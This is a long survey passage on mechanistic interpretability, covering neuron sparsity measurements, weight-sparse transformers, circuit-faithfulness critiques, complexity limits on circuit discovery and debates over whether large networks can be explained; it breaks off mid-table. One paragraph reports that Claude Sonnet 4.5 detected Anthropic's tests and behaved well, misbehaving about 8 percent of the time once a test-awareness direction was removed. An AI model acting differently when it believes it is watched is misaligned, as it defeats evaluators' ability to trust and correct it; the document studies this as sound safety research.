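Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each word piece to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each word piece, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. This means that a neuron matters mainly on the few occasions when it fires strongly, not that most neurons are useless, because a different 320 are strongest for each word piece. According to the paper, most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3 percent and the bottom 3 percent of its activations.

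These numbers come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same procedure to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every word piece. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest dense model in each family.

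| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises from 14,000 to 286,000. Looking at each of those neurons for one second to account for a single word piece would take about 80 hours.

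The limits hypothesis predicts this kind of growth, since a longer list of active parts means a longer explanation. But the number of neurons is probably higher than necessary. The procedure ranks neurons by how strongly they fire, which is a rough guide to importance because a strong activation may have little effect on later layers. A better ranking should reach the same loss with fewer neurons. Factors other than model size also affect the number, since the largest OLMo needs fewer neurons than the smallest Granite despite having more than three times as many parameters.

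The contrast with Arora's 200 neurons also shows that the size of an explanation depends heavily on what it has to explain. Preserving nearly everything that Llama or Gemma predicts requires keeping whatever affects any of the thousands of possible next words, but nearly all of that can be ignored when explaining why a model prefers "are" to "is". The growth in the table suggests that a complete account of a large model will be hard to produce, but it doesn't show whether explanations of single choices grow at all.

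inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire result looks less striking when the count includes every active neuron. Besides the experts that the router picks, the Qwen model has a shared expert that always runs, and Tigges's team had left it untouched. With its neurons included, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8. If the procedure ranks all of them together, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

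The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, a neuron in that expert will seem selective for numbers because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups that a standard sorting algorithm made from the same word pieces. The neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not apply there because that router's choice depends much less on which word piece it receives.

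A model's ability can also drop sharply when its loss rises only slightly, as Gao's team had seen in GPT-4. The 2.9 percent would be more informative alongside that team's other measure, the computing power needed to train an equally good model.

### Ninety percent and a hundredth of one percent

Cammarata's essay drew praise and criticism far beyond the field. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. However, Chris Potts, who had earlier argued against pessimism about interpretability, said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less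 than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

Potts's complaint was fair when he made it in October, because the essay gives its main percentages only as preliminary estimates. The companion paper came out three weeks later with tests that other people can repeat, and inneratom-ai has already repeated one of them. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90 percent figure, although inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so. Nanda's judgement is harder to dismiss, because the new results concern what neurons respond to and contribute, while much of what researchers still don't understand is how large groups of neurons work together.

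Cammarata accepts part of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. He also said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Cammarata and Hilton can both be right because their percentages have different denominators. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles whose main job someone can name. Hilton's is a share of everything that goes on inside a model, including how each neuron computes its activation, how attention heads move information, and how all the parts combine to produce an answer. There is no agreed unit for counting all that, so his figure is best read as a judgement that the understood part is tiny.

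Labels for the poles cover little of what Hilton has in mind. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, where the earlier neuron could affect the later one. Most of these pairs probably have no noticeable effect, but a list of 3.3 million labels doesn't identify the ones that do.

Researchers can also succeed in explaining individual parts of a model and still fail to explain whole behaviours. Suppose a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, each label has a 90 percent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all 200 labels are right is less than one in a billion. Requiring every label to be right is too strict, since an explanation can be useful even if some are wrong, but the example shows why nobody can convert a score for neurons into a score for models. To score an explanation of a whole model, researchers would have to use the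 labels to predict what the model does and count how often the predictions are right.

Hilton's figure measures how much work remains, so people can accept it and still disagree about how hard that work will be. Cammarata's claim bears on the difficulty. Under superposition, researchers first have to untangle a model's neurons with a second network, which adds its own errors. If most neurons are already readable, researchers can skip that step and work on the connections.

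## Weight-sparse transformers: training a network to be readable

Ordinary training improves a network's predictions without regard to whether anyone can understand how it makes them. If a different kind of training can produce a readable network, some of the opacity comes from the training method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on small language models at OpenAI.

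### Setting almost every weight to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every entry in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and entries. Gao's team limited these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each grid of weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in a dense network. With so few connections, spreading a concept widely uses up ones that the network needs for other things.

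The models learned to continue Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. To find the circuit for a task, a second program learned an on-off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses in an attention head. Nodes are much smaller than the attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit. The program searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which means a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. It fixed every other node at its average activation over ordinary training text.

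### How the model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

1. Two neurons near the input respond to the opening mark. The *quote detector* is positive for both kinds of mark. The *quote type* neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
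2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last position is always about the same positive number, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
3. The head copies the quote type to the last position. A positive number there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

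The table shows the calculation for the code `print("hello world`, using invented numbers and a query of 1. The model treats the bracket and the quotation mark as one word piece. An attention head turns each key into a share by raising *e* to the power of that key and dividing by the sum of the results.

| Word piece | Key (quote detector) | Value (quote type) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
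| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| (" | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head's output is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the model predicts a double mark. With a single opening mark, the value would be −1 and the output −0.98.

The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit. They also checked one of the circuit's nodes across all the training text and found that it was positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a good example, and others were less clean. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 it uses, so someone who did not know the task could probably have found the algorithm by following them.

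The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about one working day on each. Interpreting the curve detectors in InceptionV1 had taken months.

### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one square bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

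Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 word pieces has an average of 0.2. If the list grows to 40 word pieces, the average falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 for a short flat list with one bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, even with nothing ablated. They also made it close a flat list wrongly by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

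This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted surprising mistakes by the whole model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may count in a similar way. But the circuit is less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out components with another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace it without knowing the task.

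### The price of sparsity

On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When the team enlarged a model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better, since there were more possible connections to choose from during training.

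So the trade-off improves with scale, but only in the range the team could test. They could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this limit as a challenge in November 2026.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fast when they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second with blocks and about 60 trillion without them. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and conclude that their method will never produce a frontier model.

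### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Since companies will keep using dense models, the team tried to explain a dense model using a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. Training rewarded the pair for correct predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

The researchers then changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to end the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

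Both models had only four layers, and the test doesn't establish that they use the same circuit. The dense model could represent the quote type in a way the bridge can translate and still use a different circuit. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, and steering with autoencoder features also changes a model's output without explaining how the model computed it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) more directly rewrites a dense model's own weight grids as combinations of sparse ones, without training a separate replacement.

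### Circuits that the whole model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on small models trained on children's stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked readable. But some of the circuits misrepresented the models they came from.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would do a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a girl and "is" if it mentioned a boy. The program found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy. A circuit for choosing "she" or "he" needed only about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more nodes, but the model had never learned that task, and the program had produced the behaviour by choosing what to delete.

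Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. To find circuits, Drori used only sentences that named one boy and one girl. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two methods give different answers when both names belong to boys or both to girls. The whole model chose correctly in 81 percent of those cases, so it was mostly matching the first name. Many of the 77 circuits that met the target loss nearly always got those cases wrong.

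Drori blames the search program, not sparse training. The tests also set deleted activations to zero, while Gao's set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but it also produced circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Until someone repeats the comparison with a better search, we can't be sure that the circuits in sparse models are 16 times smaller. This problem doesn't affect the successful prediction about long lists, because that prediction concerned the whole model.

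### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed a single weight, found the text where its removal changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied.

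Suppose removing a weight raises the loss, and restoring it only where the rule applies undoes 80 percent of that increase, while restoring it everywhere else undoes 10 percent. The rule would pass, because the researchers required at least 75 percent in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second. A rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
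|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text, and it favours sparsity by a factor of six. Still, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

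### Limiting active neurons instead

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could fire instead of making the weights sparse. Their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which at most 8 are active for any word piece. Given descriptions of the neurons, a language model correctly predicted whether a neuron would fire on a new passage 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons nearly reproduced the model's confidence in its answer.

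Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. However, the largest model in the study is tiny, and nobody knows whether this holds for models people use.

Networks like this are also useful for checking other tools, because researchers know which units the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the directions they found with the neurons' real output vectors. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The team then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Like the toy models of superposition, this result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

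### Leo Gao's case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares partial methods to looking for a fault in a program by printing out a few values, which give small and sometimes misleading clues. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program, quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. He also thinks it is more likely to carry over to future models, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

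Gao cites circuit size as evidence of progress. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the layers of neurons. His team explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built a new model instead of explaining an existing one. He also writes that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations.

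His next goal is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Researchers could look in it for patterns that recur in larger models, which would make the larger models easier to study. This depends on the universality claim that Olah's team made about image networks. The claim has some support, since sparse and dense models do badly at predicting the same word pieces and both make mistakes on long lists, though two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

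Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that the plan will produce useful results in time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team sees no sign that readable models will become cheap enough for frontier use, and argues that partial understanding of the models people use is already valuable. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become good at detecting them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

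The example shows that researchers can do useful work without complete understanding. It does not answer Gao's worry, because the researchers could not tell from the 8 percent whether other problems were hidden. Gao's paper acknowledges that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". This is the limits hypothesis, and sparse training on small models cannot rule it out.

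### Cynthia Rudin's case against using black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a stronger claim about a different kind of model. She argues that for many important decisions a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, so nobody needs the black box or an explanation of it.

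Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that three if-then rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. The simple model is also easier to use correctly. If staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

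COMPAS also shows how a plausible explanation can be wrong. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to imitate the program's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a model that uses race can match the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

Rudin thinks companies keep selling complex models partly because they could not charge much for three rules, and she sees no remedy except policy.

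### Rashomon sets

Rudin uses what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that fit a set of data about equally well, to explain why simple models do so well.

Rashomon set = all models whose error ≤ lowest error + a small tolerance

Suppose a court has records of 1,000 people it released (the numbers are invented). A complex model predicts the outcome correctly for 680 of them, and a three-rule model does so for 670. With 1,000 people, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the court can't tell which model is better. Both models belong to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is one percentage point.

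Noise makes such ties common. Two people of the same age with the same record may behave differently after release, and no model that uses only age and record can predict both correctly. This limits the accuracy of every model and often leaves many different models close to that limit. Rudin told Ella Scallan in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy data.

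A large Rashomon set makes a simple model likely but does not guarantee one, so someone still has to search for it. If they find one, it can replace the complex model, which then no longer needs to be explained. The simple model doesn't explain the complex one, because two models in the set can rely on different information.

Readable models can even be more accurate in practice. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance on the same data differed by at most 1 percent. Engineers could follow the simple models and spot errors in the data used to build them, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the method.

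### Where no equal alternative is known

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or blood pressure. Loan decisions, criminal risk scores and many medical predictions use this kind of data. She is more cautious about images, where neural networks have a large advantage, and says only that designers can make some parts of these networks interpretable without losing accuracy.

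The argument does not apply to general language models. A word piece has no fixed meaning the way a column for age does, and there is far more data. With a billion examples instead of 1,000, the margin of error shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.003, so even a slight advantage for the complex model is measurable. Larger language models do predict text better, and no short list of rules predicts it nearly as well.

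However, a readable language model need not be small. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Before the model produces a word, its activations pass through a layer trained to represent more than 33,000 named concepts. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from unnamed parts, so users can see which concepts raised a word's score, and strengthen or weaken them.

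The model scores within about 10 percent of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests across a 1,000-fold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance by a small, constant amount. This is good evidence that a language model can be made more interpretable without becoming much worse.

But the exact sum describes only the last step. If a concept for contract law makes a word more likely, the sum doesn't explain how the model computed that contract law was relevant. The earlier layers do that computation, and they are an ordinary dense transformer. The concept layer holds only 4 percent of the model's parameters.

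## Mathematical and human limits on explanation

When researchers fail to explain a network, defenders of the effort hypothesis can always blame inadequate tools or too little time. A proof that some kind of explanation is impossible would be harder to answer, because more work could not overturn it. In 2025, theorists published results that look like such proofs, some about how hard circuits are to find and others about how many explanations can fit one network. Critics of interpretability also argue, less formally, that a huge network has no short summary, and that people might not be able to follow one even if it existed.

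### Searching for the smallest circuit

How hard it is to find a circuit in a neural network depends on whether there is a shortcut that avoids testing every possibility. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to try them all. A list of 144 names has even more possible orders, over 10²⁴⁹, but a computer can alphabetise it in an instant because it doesn't have to try each one.

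Many versions of the search for a circuit almost certainly have no method that stays fast as networks grow. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed that these versions are NP-hard for networks made only of layers of neurons. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or cube. A tractable method for any NP-hard problem would also give tractable methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and logic for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this has not been proved.

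| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| At most *k* neurons that give the network's answer on their own | NP-complete | Harder still |
| At most *k* neurons whose ablation changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most *k* neurons that overlap with every circuit giving the answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable | Unknown |
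| A circuit that gives the answer, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable | Unknown |

A problem is "NP-complete" if it is NP-hard but anyone who guesses a solution can check it quickly. For a known input, the check is to run the circuit and compare its answer with the network's. Nobody can check a circuit that way on every possible input, so the top right entry belongs to a harder class.

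Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the problems stay hard for networks with few layers. They stay hard even if the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or if the method is allowed to fail occasionally. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so researchers have no efficient way to learn whether good circuits are common enough to find by chance.

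The problem in the last row of the table is tractable because a binary search can solve it. Suppose a researcher puts the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The network gives its answer with no neurons removed, and normally doesn't with all of them removed. If it still gives the answer after losing the first half, there must be a breaking point in the second half. Otherwise, there is one in the first. By halving the range repeatedly, the researcher needs about 19 tests to find a breaking point among the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons still in place just before that point form a working circuit, and removing the next neuron breaks it. But the circuit may include hundreds of thousands of other neurons that contribute nothing.

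Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and think they are what current search programs actually find. ACDC, for example, deletes one connection at a time and finishes in a tractable number of steps, so it is unlikely to be solving an NP-hard problem. That would help explain why published circuits contain superfluous parts, and why some work on the test sentences but fail on others.

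Checking whether a network's answer stays the same no matter which combination of neurons is removed is intractable in general. But if the researcher suspects a particular group of 20 neurons, there are only about a million combinations to try, which is manageable.

### Worst cases and trained networks

An NP-hardness proof shows that every fast method for finding a network's smallest circuit fails on some networks. Such proofs usually translate a problem already known to be hard into a network, so that finding the network's smallest circuit also solves the original problem. Nobody has shown that training on text or photographs produces networks like the ones constructed in these proofs.

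Problems that are hard in general can still have easy cases. A well-known example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. It is NP-complete, yet computer programs often solve the formulas that engineers care about. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could efficiently translate the NP-complete circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use these programs to solve them. The versions of the circuit problems that cover every possible input cannot be translated efficiently in this way.

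Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far "speaks against this". They mean experiments in which search programs returned unfaithful or unnecessarily large circuits. This evidence is weaker than the theorems, because some of those failures came from mismatched ablations in the tests, as Miller's team found with two tiny transformers. Those transformers were far easier to analyze than a language model, so it remains open whether the networks people use have such a structure.

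The theorems also concern only how hard it is to *find* a circuit. The smallest circuit for a behaviour might be nearly impossible to find but simple enough to explain in a paragraph, or easy to find but far too large to read. Researchers often don't need the smallest one. Cammarata's team found the curve detectors by looking at images that activated them, and the theorems don't rule out similar luck with other circuits.

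If the conjecture behind them is right, the results rule out a fast program that always finds the smallest faithful circuit in any network. Replacing human researchers with AI agents would not change this, since in the worst case each extra neuron can double the work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Such methods will have to guarantee something weaker than the smallest circuit or rely on properties that real networks happen to have.

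### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Finding a circuit that passes every test does not settle what the network computes, because a different circuit may pass too. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on logical operations such as XOR, which were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation. One XOR network contained 85 different circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The team could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a single small network.

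The hand-built XOR network, with its two hidden neurons, shows how this can happen. A logical explanation is that the output is 1 if at least one input is on, unless both are. An arithmetical explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The two explanations agree on all four inputs, but they make different predictions when someone holds hidden neuron h2 at zero and turns both inputs on. The logical explanation then predicts an output of 1, and the arithmetical explanation predicts 2. The network outputs 2, which matches the arithmetical explanation. But a researcher who treats every output above one half as a 1 could not use this test to tell the explanations apart.

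So the number of explanations that survive depends partly on how strict the tests are, and some popular tests are less strict than they sound. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines the three tests that Wang's team used to check whether the name circuit in GPT-2 small was faithful, complete and minimal. It shows that a circuit can pass all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. Some circuits that fail the completeness test even pass it after losing a component.

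Two explanations that both pass the usual tests can be compatible. They may describe the same computation in different detail, or each may capture part of it, as the matrix and coset accounts of one small network turned out to do. It is more worrying when two explanations agree on everything researchers have tried but predict different behavior in new cases. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. The 45,000 explanations don't refute that argument, but they do show that passing the usual tests is poor evidence that anyone has found the explanation the network contains.

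### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is the most general way to say that a network carries out an algorithm. A map matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a good explanation of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

The passage "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on a passage in which the person named first does the giving, copy the part of the activations thought to hold the variable, and insert it into the run on the mango passage. If the explanation is right, the network should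 now answer "Kristi". The explanation's score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

The researchers apply the map φ to a list of activations h, replace one part of the result, and then reverse the map to get activations that the network can continue computing from.

z = φ(h)

h′ = φ⁻¹(z with one part replaced)

Most studies use a linear φ, so each number in z is a weighted sum of the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers.

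The reason is that the map can supply the algorithm's values itself, just as a long enough codebook can make any text stand for any message. The argument assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. If four inputs produce activations of 0.13, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.90 in one layer, those numbers identify the inputs, so a lookup table can assign each number the value that the algorithm's variable should have. The argument also assumes that some setting of the layer produces each possible answer. After a swap, the table can therefore send the network to a setting that gives the algorithm's answer.

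Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used the task of naming Juana on models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models could do the task, but maps built from small neural networks matched the algorithm to every model. These maps scored 100 percent even on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

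Linear maps gave much more sensible scores, which rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Restricting φ to linear functions therefore fixes the definition, but it requires assuming that networks store information linearly. Many features do seem to be stored that way, though researchers have found exceptions. The fix is also imperfect because the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps had learned part of the task themselves.

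A second safeguard is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex map on names absent from its training data, it scored low, so it had fit particular names rather than the model's general way of using names. Untrained networks are also a useful control, as they were for sparse autoencoders.

These results cast more doubt on one kind of evidence than on the possibility of explanation. A high score from a very flexible map is almost no evidence for an explanation by itself. Gao's team predicted from a circuit that a sparse model would close long Python lists wrongly, and it did. They didn't need a flexible map to test that prediction.

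### Whether a huge network has a short summary

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability has failed to give insight into AI behaviour because of "a flawed foundational assumption". They say that a very large model may have no summary that is both faithful and short enough for a person to understand. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation.

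Simple counting partly supports this argument. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits. There are far fewer possible pages than possible networks, so most networks cannot be described exactly on one page. Even a thousand books of a million characters each hold only half as many bits as the network.

But the count treats every setting of the weights as equally likely, and training doesn't pick weights at random. At the start of training, the network that learned modular addition had random weights and no short description. By the end, a few waves accounted for nearly all the variation in its scores.

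A language model has to store a great many facts, and no short description can cover them all. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, but one sentence can explain how it works. If a model stores and retrieves its facts in a few standard ways, people could understand those ways without learning every fact. The compression argument would then be correct about the model's contents but much weaker about its methods. If the model instead uses a separate method for each fact or type of sentence, the list of methods is long too. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, but 75 circuits for a copying task share a core.

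A summary can also be useful without being complete. Simon and colleagues remark that a map of the world at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use. They want a theory that leaves out detail to provide insight. The account of how the sparse model closes Python lists was incomplete too, but it still predicted the model's mistakes.

People can understand how a system works without being able to predict its every output. The programmers of a traditional chess engine know exactly how it chooses a move, but they still have to run it to learn which move it will choose. This distinction answers a related objection, that for some systems no prediction is faster than running the system and watching. That may well be true of a capable AI agent acting in a changing world, but it would not rule out understanding the agent's mechanism.

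How much a summary can leave out depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know why a model keeps making a certain kind of mistake can ignore the rest of its behaviour, but someone who wants to certify that it never does anything dangerous has to account for all of it. A summary that correctly predicts 999 of every 1,000 responses would be wrong about a thousand in a million, and those could include all the dangerous ones. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, some networks can contain behaviour that nobody could find by inspecting them with a realistic amount of computing power. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore stronger against the hope of a complete guarantee than against explanations of particular behaviours.

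### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

A correct explanation of reasonable length could still be useless if it relies on ideas that no person has. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will, probably soon, solve physics problems in ways that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because he sees the goal of physics as understanding things from first principles. His remarks appear in a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). But Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

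Amodei writes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns it relies on are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight. He adds that recent papers had shown that interpretability can help with these patterns.

Researchers have tested the worry with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. It learned from no human games, so it might have ideas that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters.

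AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Schut's team looked for directions in the network's activations that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and favoured directions that used as few activations as possible. They kept a direction only if it carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. The concept it represented also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent without the concept could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves.

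The grandmasters received no definitions of the concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, choosing a move in each position. They then saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The study gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

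| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
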